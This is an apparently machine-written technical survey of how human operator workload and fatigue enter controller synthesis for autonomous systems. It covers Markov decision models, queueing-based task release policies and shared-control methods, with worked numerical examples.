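# Human operator workload and fatigue in controller synthesis for autonomous systems

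## Operators, workload, fatigue and controller synthesis: the background

Controller synthesis automatically computes a controller, the rule that determines what a machine does next. The computation starts from a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings and a precise statement of what the machine must achieve. Engineers have used controller synthesis to plan drone missions and in case studies of autonomous driving in cities. Most such machines still depend on a human operator, who supervises them, assists them or takes over from them, and who may be overloaded, bored or tired at a critical moment. Since 2009, researchers have tried to include the operator's changing condition in the model used to compute the controller.

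Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, describe a typical case. A drone watches six points on a road network. It flies itself and picks most of its own route, while a person on the ground steers its camera and decides whether the pictures are good enough. If they are not, the drone circles the point again so the operator can retry. Each repeat takes time and adds to the operator's workload, which is tiring, and tired operators take more bad pictures. How long a route takes therefore depends partly on who the operator is and how long they have been working.

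### Workload, fatigue and long watches

Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions of workload and found none that everyone accepts. Most compare the demands of a task with the limited mental resources of the person doing it. Here too, workload means the demand that current tasks place on the operator relative to what the operator can handle. Watching two drones may be a light workload for a veteran and a heavy one for a trainee, and either person's workload can change from one minute to the next.

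A quantity like that is hard to write into an equation, so engineers often use a cruder stand-in, utilisation: the recent share of time an operator has been busy, from 0 to 1. Jog, La and colleagues (2019), in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, give two formulas for it. Let U(k) be 1 if the operator is busy in minute k and 0 otherwise. The moving average over the last T minutes is

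W(k) = [U(k−1) + U(k−2) + … + U(k−T)] / T

so an operator who was busy for seven of the last ten minutes has a utilisation of 0.7. The alternative lets old work fade. Slightly rearranged, it reads

W(k+1) = α·W(k) + (1−α)·U(k)

where α, the forgetting factor, lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, an operator who starts rested and works ten minutes without a pause reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and ten idle minutes then bring the figure down to about 0.23. The fading version suits a controller better, since it needs one stored number where the ten-minute window needs ten. Both versions count minutes and ignore how hard the minutes were, unless the modeller lets U take larger values for harder work. Nor is a low figure always good news: by the inverted-U law, which some queue models build in, people perform best at a middling load.

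The International Civil Aviation Organization's *cabin crew fatigue management* page describes fatigue as a state of reduced mental or physical capability and lists sleep loss, long wakefulness, the body's daily rhythm and workload as causes. A controller that assigns tasks can affect workload but not how much the operator has slept. Models used in controller synthesis therefore define fatigue more narrowly, as a decline in the operator's performance that builds up with time or tasks and may recover with rest.

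When people watch for rare signals over a long period, they miss more of them as time passes, a well-documented decline called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, well-trained and motivated British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their flights went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that occasionally made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found a similar pace. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition* (1993), reports that the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. The decline can also be faster. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025),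 in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which it appears within 3 minutes, where people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays up slightly longer than the rest. A model in which the operator's accuracy falls evenly over an eight-hour shift therefore doesn't fit this kind of work.

However, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that the familiar curve, a steep drop and then a plateau, describes group averages and seldom fits one person's record. They also cite a study of people reading mammograms that found no loss of sensitivity over time, perhaps because the stakes were real. Psychologists still dispute what declines. Someone who misses more signals may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or only more reluctant to say "yes". Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute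 to 1963, when two of the earliest experiments to separate these explanations reached opposite conclusions. The difference would matter for the drone, because an operator who becomes reluctant sends it round too often, whereas one who can no longer judge a picture also accepts bad ones.

There is less doubt about remedies. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement. Of these, a controller can schedule the break. He also found that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

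### A model with three states

To compute a controller, an engineer needs a mathematical model of the machine and the operator. A common choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and known probabilities for the state that follows each action. As an invented example, suppose a drone has a single target to photograph. It is in one of three states: *looking*, with no usable picture yet; *done*; or *detected* by an adversary. The mission ends in *done* or *detected*. While looking, the drone can pass high or low over the target.

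| Action while looking | Good picture (done) | No good picture (still looking) | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pass | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Low pass | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Feng and colleagues call it a strategy. The two simplest policies here are to always fly high and to always fly low.

What the drone must achieve goes into a specification. Temporal logic is a language for exact statements about behaviour over time, and Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, set out its main operators, among them □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The drone's specification is

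□ ¬detected ∧ ◇ done

or, in words, "never be detected, and eventually get the picture". The formula makes no mention of time or of the operator's effort.

If x is the probability that the high policy satisfies the specification, then x = 0.50 + 0.49x, because a high pass succeeds at once with probability 0.50 and returns the drone to its starting point with probability 0.49, where its chance of success is again x. This gives x = 0.50/0.51, or 98.0 percent. The same calculation for the low policy gives 0.80/0.85, or 94.1 percent. When the goal is to find the safest policy, synthesis therefore returns "always fly high" and its 98.0 percent success probability. If the requirement were a success probability of at least 99 percent, synthesis would return a proof that no such policy exists. Real problems have thousands of states or more, and software does the arithmetic, but the principle is the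 same.

### Where the operator enters

An operator can enter a model of this kind through its probabilities, its objectives or its constraints.

The model's probabilities already reflect the operator's performance, since the 0.50 in the table depends on both the drone's altitude and the operator's skill with the camera. Suppose the operator is fresh for the first pass and tired from then on, and that a tired operator gets a good picture from a high pass only 30 percent of the time. An MDP has no memory beyond its present state, so the modeller has to split *looking* into two states, one with a fresh operator and one with a tired one. Under the high policy, the chance of failure then rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percent, and the expected number of passes from about 2.0 to 2.6. The adversary and the drone behave as before, so all the added risk comes from the extra passes. Feng and colleagues use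 the same method with a counter in the model, which tracks the operator's camera tasks and lowers accuracy once the count reaches a threshold.

Splitting the state into fresh and tired versions helps only if the controller can tell which one it is in, and it cannot observe tiredness directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the controller must infer from observations. The controller keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation. For example, a high pass fails to produce a usable picture 49 percent of the time with a fresh operator and 69 percent of the time with a tired one. If the controller initially gives a 50 percent probability that the operator is tired, that probability rises to 58 percent after one failed pass and 74 percent after three in a row. The policy must give an action for every possible belief,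 and there are infinitely many beliefs even with only two hidden states, which makes POMDPs much harder to solve than MDPs.

Operators also make choices of their own, and a modeller may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to them. A stochastic game handles this by treating the operator as a second player who picks some of the actions. Synthesis then looks for a policy that works whatever the operator does. Suppose the controller chooses the height of odd-numbered passes and a fresh operator chooses the height of even-numbered ones. If the modeller assumes that the operator picks high or low with equal probability, the problem is an ordinary MDP and the best policy succeeds 97.1 percent of the time. In the game, with no assumption about the operator's choices, the controller can guarantee a success rate of 96.3 percent. Feng and colleagues use the worst case when they are unable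 or unwilling to restrict what the operator may do, not because they regard operators as hostile.

Operator effort can also be an objective to minimize. If every pass is a task for the camera operator, the high policy, which is safer, requires an average of 1.96 tasks per mission, compared with 1.18 for the low policy. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, similarly trade off human effort against the probability of satisfying a temporal logic specification.

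Operator effort can also be treated as a constraint. A constrained MDP optimises one quantity while keeping others within set limits. If the limit is an average of 1.5 passes per mission, the "always high" policy exceeds it and the "always low" policy leaves some of it unused. An optimal policy chooses between them at random before each mission, picking "always high" with probability 0.41, for a failure rate of 4.3 percent. Randomising can be optimal because the limit applies to the average, as is usual in constrained MDPs. An operator could therefore still make six passes on a bad day. To cap passes on every mission, a modeller has to count them in the state and forbid any pass that would exceed the cap.

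### Putting failure and effort on one scale, or not

When there are two objectives, someone has to specify how they relate. Three hypothetical policies for a longer mission show why that choice matters.

| Policy | Chance of failure | Operator hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 |
| B | 3% | 7 |
| C | 5% | 2 |

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between failure and operator hours. If one percentage point of failure is worth 3 operator hours, A scores 3 + 10 = 13, B scores 9 + 7 = 16 and C scores 15 + 2 = 17, so A is best, with the lowest score. At 1 hour per point, the scores are 11, 10 and 7, and C is best. The best choice changes from C to A at 2 hours per point. B is never best, because it would need a rate below 1.5 to beat A and above 2.5 to beat C.

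Yet B is a reasonable compromise, and a Pareto front includes it, along with A and C. The front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A policy with a 4 percent chance of failure and 9 operator hours would not be on it, because B is better on both counts. A person can then choose from the front after seeing how much risk an hour of rest adds.

Fu and Topcu avoid plain weighted sums because of policies like B. They use Tchebychev scalarisation, which compares each policy with an ideal made of the best value in each column, here 1 percent and 2 hours, and picks the policy whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest. If one percentage point counts as much as 2 hours, the worst shortfall is 8 hours for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, so the method picks B. However, choosing between A and C by a fair coin toss gives an average of 3 percent and 6 hours, which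 beats B. B's disadvantage under the weighted sum is therefore justified if the designer accepts random policies and cares only about averages, but not if the operator needs to know in advance whether the shift will last two hours or ten.

The remaining method puts a limit on one column and optimises the other. If the designer limits failure to at most 3 percent and then minimises hours, the method selects B, provided randomising between policies is not allowed. No policy on the list meets a failure limit of half a percent.

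Under a weighted sum, any increase in the chance of failure becomes acceptable if it saves enough operator hours. Under a limit, the failure rate must stay at or below 3 percent, however many hours a higher rate would save. The claim that a controller "balances safety and workload" can describe either method, so the formula is needed to tell which one was used.

### What "provably correct" covers

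Synthesis produces a proof about the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". For the drone with the camera, the theorem is that a machine that behaves exactly as the table prescribes will succeed 98.0 percent of the time under the high policy. If the person operating the camera is tired from the first pass, the true figure is 96.8 percent. Every step in the proof is correct, but the 0.50 in the model was wrong. If the requirement is 97.5 percent, this controller meets it in the model but not in flight.

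Any model of a physical system depends on uncertain numbers, but the numbers for a human operator are less certain than most. An engineer can measure a drone's fuel consumption on a test flight and expect much the same figure next week. But a 0.50 probability of a good picture depends on who the operator is, the time of day and how many attempts the operator has already made. Feng and colleagues had no data from a real operator. They say that their numbers are fictional, with trends taken from human factors research, and that they aimed to demonstrate the method.

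A model's structure can also be wrong, and more accurate parameters will not fix that. If the modelled operator tires after a certain number of tasks and never recovers, a break has no effect, so a controller that minimises mission time will never schedule one, even though Mackworth found that half-hour rests help. The worst-case analysis of a stochastic game does not solve this problem either. The 96.3 percent guarantee covers every choice of height the operator might make, but it relies on the same table for the chance of a good picture. If fatigue lowers that chance only on high passes, the guarantee falls to about 95.0 percent.

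## Operators modelled as queues, from 2009

A group of drones sends pictures of possible targets to an operator, who decides whether each one shows a friend or a foe. Pictures that arrive while the operator is busy have to wait. Savla, Temple and Frazzoli studied a system of this kind in 2008, in *Human-in-the-loop vehicle routing policies for dynamic environments*, where vehicles gather the information and people supply the judgement. Queueing theory, the study of waiting lines, is the natural way to model such a system. Siew (2011), in *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues*, traces the theory to the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who wanted to know how many telephone operators a given volume of calls required.

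In the simplest textbook queue, the server always works at the same speed. In Savla and Frazzoli's *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), the operator's speed depends on how busy they have recently been. Even when all tasks are alike, a controller must therefore decide whether to hand over the next one immediately or let the operator rest first.

### Utilisation and speed

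Savla and Frazzoli track the operator's utilisation, x, with a continuous version of the fading average described earlier:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

Here b, like U in that average, is 1 while the operator is busy and 0 while they are idle. The time constant τ determines how quickly the influence of past work fades. A τ of about 9.5 minutes corresponds to the forgetting factor of 0.9 per minute used above.

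A task that begins when utilisation is x takes S(x) seconds. Savla and Frazzoli assume only that S is positive, continuous and convex, so once it starts to rise it cannot fall again. They have in mind a U-shaped curve, where the operator is slow after a long idle spell, fastest at a moderate load and slow again when overworked. Identical tasks arrive at a steady rate of λ per second, and the operator takes them in order of arrival. When the operator is free, the controller either releases the next task or holds it back. It can't interrupt or discard tasks.

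The aim is to cope with the highest possible arrival rate, where coping means only that the queue does not grow without limit.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that S(x) = 40 − 80x + 80x² seconds. An operator takes 40 seconds per task when fully rested or after working for hours without a break, and 20 seconds at a utilisation of 0.5. Suppose also that τ is long enough that a single task hardly changes x. To stay at utilisation x, the operator must be busy for a share x of the time, and so must start a task every S(x)/x seconds.

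| Utilisation | Work per task (s) | Rest per task (s) | Time between tasks (s) | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 90 |
| 0.60 | 20.8 | 13.9 | 34.7 | 104 |
| 0.71 | 23.5 | 9.6 | 33.1 | 109 |
| 0.80 | 27.2 | 6.8 | 34.0 | 106 |
| 0.90 | 32.8 | 3.6 | 36.4 | 99 |
| 1.00 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 90 |

The best utilisation minimises S(x)/x = 40/x − 80 + 80x, the average time per task including rest. The derivative is zero when x² = 1/2, so x is about 0.71, and the operator completes one task every 33 seconds. Working nonstop gives one every 40 seconds, so a rest of about ten seconds after each task raises output by 21 percent. Aiming for 0.5, the utilisation at which the operator is quickest, gives no more output than working nonstop, because the operator has to rest for 20 seconds after each 20-second task to stay there.

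If each drone sends a picture every five minutes, this operator can serve nine drones with the rests and seven without them. This calculation is one way to set a limit on vehicles per operator.

Savla and Frazzoli call a utilisation like those in the table a one-task equilibrium: the operator starts a task at x, finishes it, rests, and is back at x exactly when the next task arrives. For any τ, the equilibria at arrival rate λ are the solutions of

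S(x) = τ · ln(1 + (e^(1/(λτ)) − 1)·x)

When τ is long, the right-hand side becomes x/λ, a straight line through the origin. Raising the arrival rate flattens the line until it just touches the curve S, and the arrival rate at that point is the highest sustainable one. A shorter memory changes the example only a little. With τ at five minutes, the best operator starts each task at 0.70, finishes 23.2 seconds later at 0.72 and needs 9.4 seconds of rest to return to 0.70, for a total of 32.6 seconds.

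### Why a threshold is enough

Savla and Frazzoli prove that no schedule can beat this, including one with five tasks in a burst followed by a long break. Falling from a high utilisation to a low one takes τ·ln(high/low) seconds, which depends only on the two end points, so one can cut a long break into pieces and move each piece next to a task without changing the total. A burst of five tasks and one long break therefore takes exactly as long as five separate loops, each made of one task and the rest that returns utilisation to its level before that task. Each loop takes at least as long as the best one, which takes 33.1 seconds in the example with a long memory. By induction, n tasks that begin and end at the same utilisation take at least n times as long as the best loop.

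A schedule that ends at a different utilisation can save at most a fixed amount of time, however many tasks it contains. If tasks arrive faster than one per best loop, the queue grows for ever, whatever the controller does.

The policy that reaches this bound releases a task only when utilisation is at or below the value for the best loop. As long as tasks are waiting, the operator soon begins each one at exactly that value and so repeats the best loop.

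The controller needs a threshold even when the arrival rate is below the maximum. Suppose in the example that a task arrives every 36 seconds, which gives two equilibria, at utilisations of about 0.57 and 0.89. An operator who starts near 0.57 copes comfortably without a controller. But if a busy spell pushes utilisation above 0.89, the operator's extra slowness keeps them busier still, and with a long memory their utilisation drifts up to 1. They then complete 90 tasks an hour while 100 arrive, so the backlog grows by ten tasks an hour, although the same person could handle the same arrivals after a rest. A threshold anywhere between 0.57 and 0.89 prevents this. When τ is five minutes and the threshold is 0.70, an operator who begins at 0.95 gets no task for the first minute and a half, even if the queue is long.

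This is a small example of controller synthesis, but the specification is weak. If tasks arrive at exactly the maximum rate and 50 are already waiting, the queue stays at about 50, and every picture is nearly half an hour old when the operator opens it. This still satisfies the theorem because the queue is finite. Utilisation also doesn't account for time on shift. In the model, an operator at 0.71 works as fast in the eighth hour as in the first.

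In 2011, Savla and Frazzoli's *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* allowed tasks to differ in size and proved that this variety raises the maximum throughput, which surprised them. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so a task twice as long doesn't need twice as much rest afterwards. In their most extreme example, 99.5 percent of tasks are trivial and the rest are 200 times the average size. Throughput then comes close to that of an operator who always works at top speed and never rests. They conclude that the worst way to divide a large job is into equal pieces.

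That advice depends on the simplifying assumption that the operator's speed is fixed when a task begins. One of the giant tasks therefore takes about 70 minutes of uninterrupted work at a constant speed. A real operator would presumably tire in that time, and the advantage would shrink or vanish.

### The inverted U behind the curve

Savla and Frazzoli base the U shape of S(x) on the inverted-U law, which they cite as the Yerkes-Dodson law and state in terms of mental arousal. The law is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, whose 1908 paper, *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, reported experiments on mice.

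Each mouse had to learn to enter the brighter of two passages, and got an electric shock if it chose the darker one. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and the difference in brightness, and counted the trials the mice needed to learn. When the passages were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks produced faster learning across the range they tried. When the choice was harder, a moderate shock worked best, and the best strength was lower for the hardest discrimination. Each condition had only a few mice.

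Applying the Yerkes-Dodson law to an operator's decision times means replacing shock with arousal, arousal with utilisation, and learning a habit with performing a familiar task. Karl Halvor Teigen's *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons* (1994) traces decades of such substitutions, in which psychologists restated the law in terms of whichever concept was then current, from motivation to arousal. Another common complaint is that the law is hard to refute, because researchers who don't measure arousal separately can attribute any poor performance to too little or too much of it.

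Popular accounts of the 1908 result usually omit the easy discrimination, the part that matters most for the queue. If performance on an easy task keeps improving as the load rises, S(x) never turns upwards, and the best policy is to release each task immediately. The threshold is useful only if S rises steeply enough near full utilisation. Savla and Frazzoli assume this and consider it reasonable for operators whose performance deteriorates quickly when they are very busy.

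So the evidence that counts is from operators. Savla and Frazzoli rely mainly on a 2008 study with Nehme and Temple, in which decision times in a classification task followed a U-shaped curve:

S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds

With a long memory, this curve implies a best utilisation of 0.66 and one task every 34 seconds, compared with one every 61 seconds for nonstop work. This gain is far larger than in the invented example, but it depends heavily on the two ends of a fitted parabola. The 61 seconds comes from the right-hand end. At the left-hand end, a completely rested operator takes 99 seconds over a decision that takes 21 at the best load, which is hard to believe. Savla and Frazzoli call the study a "loose experimental justification" of the model.

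A plot of decision time against utilisation also cannot, on its own, show that heavy load slows operators down. An operator who is slow for another reason, such as inexperience, is busy for more of each hour, so the plot would slope upwards at the right even if load had no effect on speed. To rule this out, an experimenter has to set the utilisation by controlling when tasks arrive, and compare the same person at different settings.

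Siew's master's thesis, which Frazzoli supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes some way towards that. Participants answered multiple-choice verbal analogy questions while a release policy controlled their workload. Siew estimated their sensitivity to past work and curves for their speed and error rate, then sorted them into those whose speed responded to workload and those whose errors did. A single S(x) for all operators would describe the second group badly. She reports that controlling workload improved performance, and calls the experiment a proof of concept. *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Frazzoli and Savla, 2012) likewise describes its evidence from human operators as preliminary. A U shape is plausible for some people doing some tasks, but that is weak support for a threshold of 0.66 rather than 0.8.

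Siew also changed what the policy maximises. Savla and Frazzoli count all finished tasks, whereas Siew counts only correct ones. If E(x) is the probability of an error at utilisation x, the operator with a long memory should maximise x·(1 − E(x))/S(x). One of her illustrations combines E(x) = 1.9x² − 1.9x + 0.9 with the 2008 speed curve, which lowers the best utilisation from 0.66 to 0.62 because errors are rarest at 0.5. The error rate is 42.5 percent even at 0.5, so the example shows little beyond the direction of the effect.

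### Accuracy that takes time, and tasks left undone

An operator can also trade speed against accuracy by choosing how long to spend on each task. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) drops utilisation from the model and makes the time spent on each task the decision variable. The probability of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve that stays low for the first few seconds, climbs steeply and then levels off. The paper's example uses f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(5−t)), with t in seconds.

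An operator has 30 seconds and ten pictures. These are the results of dividing the time equally among some of the pictures and ignoring the others:

| Pictures attempted | Seconds each | Chance each is correct | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 12% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 73% | 3.66 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 92% | 3.70 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 99% | 2.98 |

The best policy skips six of the ten tasks and gives the other four equal time. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this form.

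They then add a penalty for waiting. In their second example, a correct answer earns one point, and each picture still in the queue loses the operator 0.02 points per second. With ten pictures waiting, each second of thought loses 0.2 points, and no amount of attention to the first picture can make up for that. By their formula, the operator should skip the first four pictures, spend 6.8 seconds on the fifth and gradually more on each later one, up to 8.9 seconds on the last. As the penalty rises, the time to spend on a picture shrinks smoothly to a critical value and then drops to zero. A quick glance is never worthwhile, because the first few seconds of looking achieve almost nothing.

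When new tasks keep arriving, Srivastava and colleagues have the controller plan ten tasks ahead, carry out the first step and plan again. If a picture arrives every two seconds and each one the operator accepts needs more than five seconds, the operator must skip at least 60 percent of the pictures to keep the queue bounded. They assume the controller knows the arrival rate and the operator's accuracy curve, and leave estimating that curve as an open problem.

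This line of work first modelled deadlines as penalties. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013) consider a drone that collects evidence from several regions and an operator who judges whether something is wrong in each. They derive the operator's accuracy from the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices between two options, in which evidence accumulates at an average rate μ with random noise of size σ. If neither answer is favoured at the start, the chance of being right after t seconds is Φ(μ√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An operator who is right 84 percent of the time after four seconds would be right 98 percent of the time after sixteen.

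The model converts each task's deadline into a rate at which the task loses value while it waits. A tighter deadline means a faster loss, but a task can still wait past its deadline if the other tasks are worth more.

Their system also allows for operator error. It treats each yes or no as a noisy signal, weighted by how reliable the operator is likely to be after that much time, and raises an alarm for a region when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. The drone then visits suspicious regions more often, so the operator's answers affect what the operator sees next. The threshold limits how often false alarms occur, assuming the accuracy model is right. The method minimises the delay before a true alarm but sets no upper limit on it.

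### Limits on utilisation

*Scheduling a Human Channel* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2018) uses the utilisation equation without S(x). The operator's reward for a task depends only on the time spent on it, and utilisation must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. Bastopcu and Ulukus point out that the same equation describes the temperature of a radio transmitter that must not overheat.

In the best schedule, the operator works without a break until utilisation reaches the maximum, then rests before each remaining task just long enough to finish it at the maximum again. In one example, the operator starts at a utilisation of 0.70, the maximum is 0.85, and there are three tasks to do in 8.8 units of time. The operator spends 2.77 units on each of the first two tasks, which brings utilisation to 0.85, then rests for 0.58 and spends 2.67 on the third.

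Unlike the operators in the decision-making queues, this one does every task, because Bastopcu and Ulukus assume that the returns on time spent on a task diminish from the first second. A little time on a neglected task is therefore always worth more than the same time added to a well-advanced one. For example, if an operator has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and accuracy after t seconds follows an invented curve of 1 − e^(−t/2), splitting the time equally among all ten gives 7.8 expected successes, while splitting it among only four gives 3.9. Whether an operator should skip tasks thus depends on the first few seconds of the accuracy curve, the shape of which is an assumption in both papers.

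In the model, the operator's utilisation never exceeds a fixed maximum. This limit is the operator's only protection, because the optimal schedule keeps utilisation as high as the limit allows and leaves it there when the session ends. Between the minimum and maximum limits, a heavy load has no effect on the quality of the work. A maximum of 0.85 therefore implies that the operator works as well at 0.84 as at 0.60, but that 0.86 is unacceptable. Bastopcu and Ulukus cite the Yerkes-Dodson law as the reason for having limits, but that law does not determine where to set them. Later researchers tried to learn such limits from the operators themselves.

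### How carefully to do each task

*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) combines most of these elements. Its example is a security officer scanning luggage at an airport. For each bag, a decision-support system recommends that the officer scan it with normal or high care, skip it, or rest. High care earns a larger reward but takes longer and tires the officer faster.

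The model's state consists of the queue length and a "cognitive state" from 0 to 1, which represents workload, stress and fatigue together. The cognitive state changes randomly but tends strongly to rise during work and fall during rest. In the numerical example, the rate of upward steps is 0.6 under normal care and 1.1 under high care, and the rate of downward steps during rest is 0.5. Mean service time is shortest at a cognitive state of 0.6. The model is a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the MDP that allows actions to last for different lengths of time.

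For an officer above the best cognitive state, the typical optimal policy moves from high care to normal care, then rest, then skipping as the queue lengthens. Below the best state, rest is unavailable, so the policy moves from high care to normal care to skipping. Gupta and Srivastava prove that this order holds when the expected durations of the actions differ by enough. When they don't, the recommendations can be erratic. In one example, skipping is optimal at some queue lengths between those for high care and normal care, and again at longer ones. Gupta and Srivastava worry that an operator would stop trusting a system whose recommendations kept switching back and forth, and suggest using the theorem to choose settings that avoid this.

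The parameters are sample values. Gupta and Srivastava assume that the system knows the officer's cognitive state from brain-wave or eye-tracking measurements, and that the officer follows every recommendation. They leave experiments with people to future work. In their model, fatigue affects only how long a scan takes. A bag scanned with high care earns the same reward whether the officer is fresh or exhausted, so the model cannot represent a tired officer who scans at the usual speed but misses a knife.

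The model also doesn't distinguish a bag containing a knife from any other bag. Skipping a bag earns no reward but takes little time, and since each waiting bag adds a penalty every second, skipping becomes attractive when the airport is busiest. Gupta and Srivastava say that a designer should ideally control arrivals so that skipping is never optimal, but the model doesn't require this. They also interpret the waiting penalty as a way to enforce a limit on average queue length, which would make the problem a constrained MDP. That would limit the length of the line but not the number of bags that go unscanned.

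The other queue models have the same gap. Savla and Frazzoli maximise the rate of finished tasks and Siew maximises the rate of correct ones, while the decision-making queues reward correct answers and penalise delay. In the ten-picture example, the operator gains as much from four correct answers about empty corridors as from four that include the intruder. A designer would have to add a constraint to require that the operator examine every picture, or that the chance of missing an intruder stay below 1 percent, and the optimal policies above might then no longer be optimal or even allowed.

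## Operator effort as an objective in shared control, from 2014

In the queue models, only the operator can do the work, and the controller decides when to release the next task. In shared control, the machine can also do the work. A robot arm can pick up an object by itself or follow a person's joystick, and a car can drive itself or hand over to its driver. The controller chooses who acts, weighing any improvement in results against the operator's effort.

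### Warning the driver in time

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) studies cars that can meet their specification only with occasional help from the driver. In its example, car A must keep car B in sight on a road divided into squares. A can see two squares ahead, and it cannot prevent a third car, C, from pulling in and blocking its view.

Li and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and the other cars. If the other cars can force a failure, the synthesis software returns their winning plan, called a counterstrategy, as a graph. Each node is a traffic situation and each edge is a move by the other cars. The algorithm cuts enough edges to make every failure unreachable from the start. It then synthesises a controller that works as long as the other cars never make the cut moves, and a monitor that alerts the driver if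 they do.

An alert must give the driver time to respond, so Li and colleagues represent the response time by a whole number of steps, T, and forbid cuts that would give fewer than T steps of warning. They cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so T = 5 covers the slowest if each step lasts half a second. The controller must also stay safe for T − 1 steps after the alert, while the driver gets ready.

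Many sets of cuts usually meet these conditions, and the algorithm picks the cheapest. Unless an edge leads straight to failure, its cost is

penalty × (steps from failure) / (number of moves open to the other cars)

where the designer sets the penalty. An early handover costs more because the person then drives for longer. A move that is one of many costs less because it is less likely, on the assumption that the other cars pick among their legal moves at random. With T = 1, A on square 4, B on square 6 and C on square 1 in the next lane, the result is an alert whenever C moves up two squares, or one square while B stands still. An ordinary attempt to overtake would therefore call on the driver, so "minimally intervening", one of the paper's four criteria, means minimal under this cost formula and not necessarily rare.

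The algorithm minimises the driver's involvement, subject to a fixed requirement of safety until the driver takes over. The safety guarantee ends at the handover. Li and colleagues allow the driver to respond to traffic in any way and leave better driver models to future work. They also let T differ between drivers, but not between the first and fifth hours of one driver's trip. If T is 2.5 seconds and a tired driver needs four, the proof doesn't cover the last 1.5 seconds.

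### Three models multiplied together

Fu and Topcu let the operator help even when the machine could finish alone, if the improvement is worth the effort. They build three MDPs. Two give the probabilities of each outcome in the same situations, one when the machine acts and the other when the human acts. The third models the operator's attention, with attention levels as states and requests such as "pay more attention" as actions. It assigns an amount of operator effort to each step. The operator can take over only at certain attention levels.

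Multiplying the models gives a single MDP. Its state is a pair (s, h), where s is the physical situation and h is the attention level. At each step the controller chooses a physical action a and a request e, and the probability of the next pair is

P(s′, h′) = P_M(s′ given s, a) × P_C(h′ given h, e)

where P_M comes from the machine's model or the human's, depending on who acts, and P_C comes from the attention model. The controller can therefore keep the machine working while it gets the operator ready.

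The state must also include progress on the specification. For "visit region 1, then region 2", a small automaton records whether the system has already visited region 1. In the combined model, the software can identify groups of states in which the system can circulate forever while satisfying the specification. Reaching such a group guarantees success, so the probability of satisfying the specification is the probability of reaching one of these groups.

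For each of these groups, the algorithm first finds the policy that requires the least operator effort while continuing to return to every state in the group. Without that condition, a robot told to patrol could save effort by stopping where the operator has little to do. The algorithm then optimises how the system reaches the groups, weighing success against effort, including the effort of staying in a group after arrival.

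Both objectives are discounted. Success at step n is weighted by γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is slightly below 1, and effort is discounted at the same rate. Without discounting, a robot that can retry forever succeeds with probability 1 under almost any policy, so fast and slow policies would score the same on the first objective. But a "discounted probability" is not a probability of success. With γ = 0.98, a policy that is certain to succeed on step 35 scores 0.50, the same as one that succeeds immediately half the time and otherwise drives into an obstacle. A designer who needs to limit the risk of collision therefore can't determine that risk from the score.

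Discounting also makes the operator's later effort count for less. At γ = 0.98, effort on step 100 counts for 14 percent as much as effort on step 1, but if the operator gets tired, later effort should count for more.

### A robot arm with two objects

In Fu and Topcu's first example, a robot arm has to put one small object and one large one into a box, and can retry after a failure. Acting alone, it succeeds on 85 percent of attempts with the small object and 50 percent with the large one. With the operator steering, the rates are 95 and 75 percent. The operator is either paying attention or not, and can steer only when paying attention. Each step has a cost of 10 if it ends with the operator paying attention and 5 if it doesn't.

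Fu and Topcu illustrate the multiplication with one transition, in which the machine puts the small object in the box while the operator responds to a request for attention. They print the calculation as 0.75 · 0.85 = 0.7225, but the correct product is 0.6375. The printed answer equals 0.85 · 0.85, which fits the machine's success rate with the small object and an 85 percent chance that the operator grants the request. The 0.75 is probably a slip, perhaps from the human's rate for the large object.

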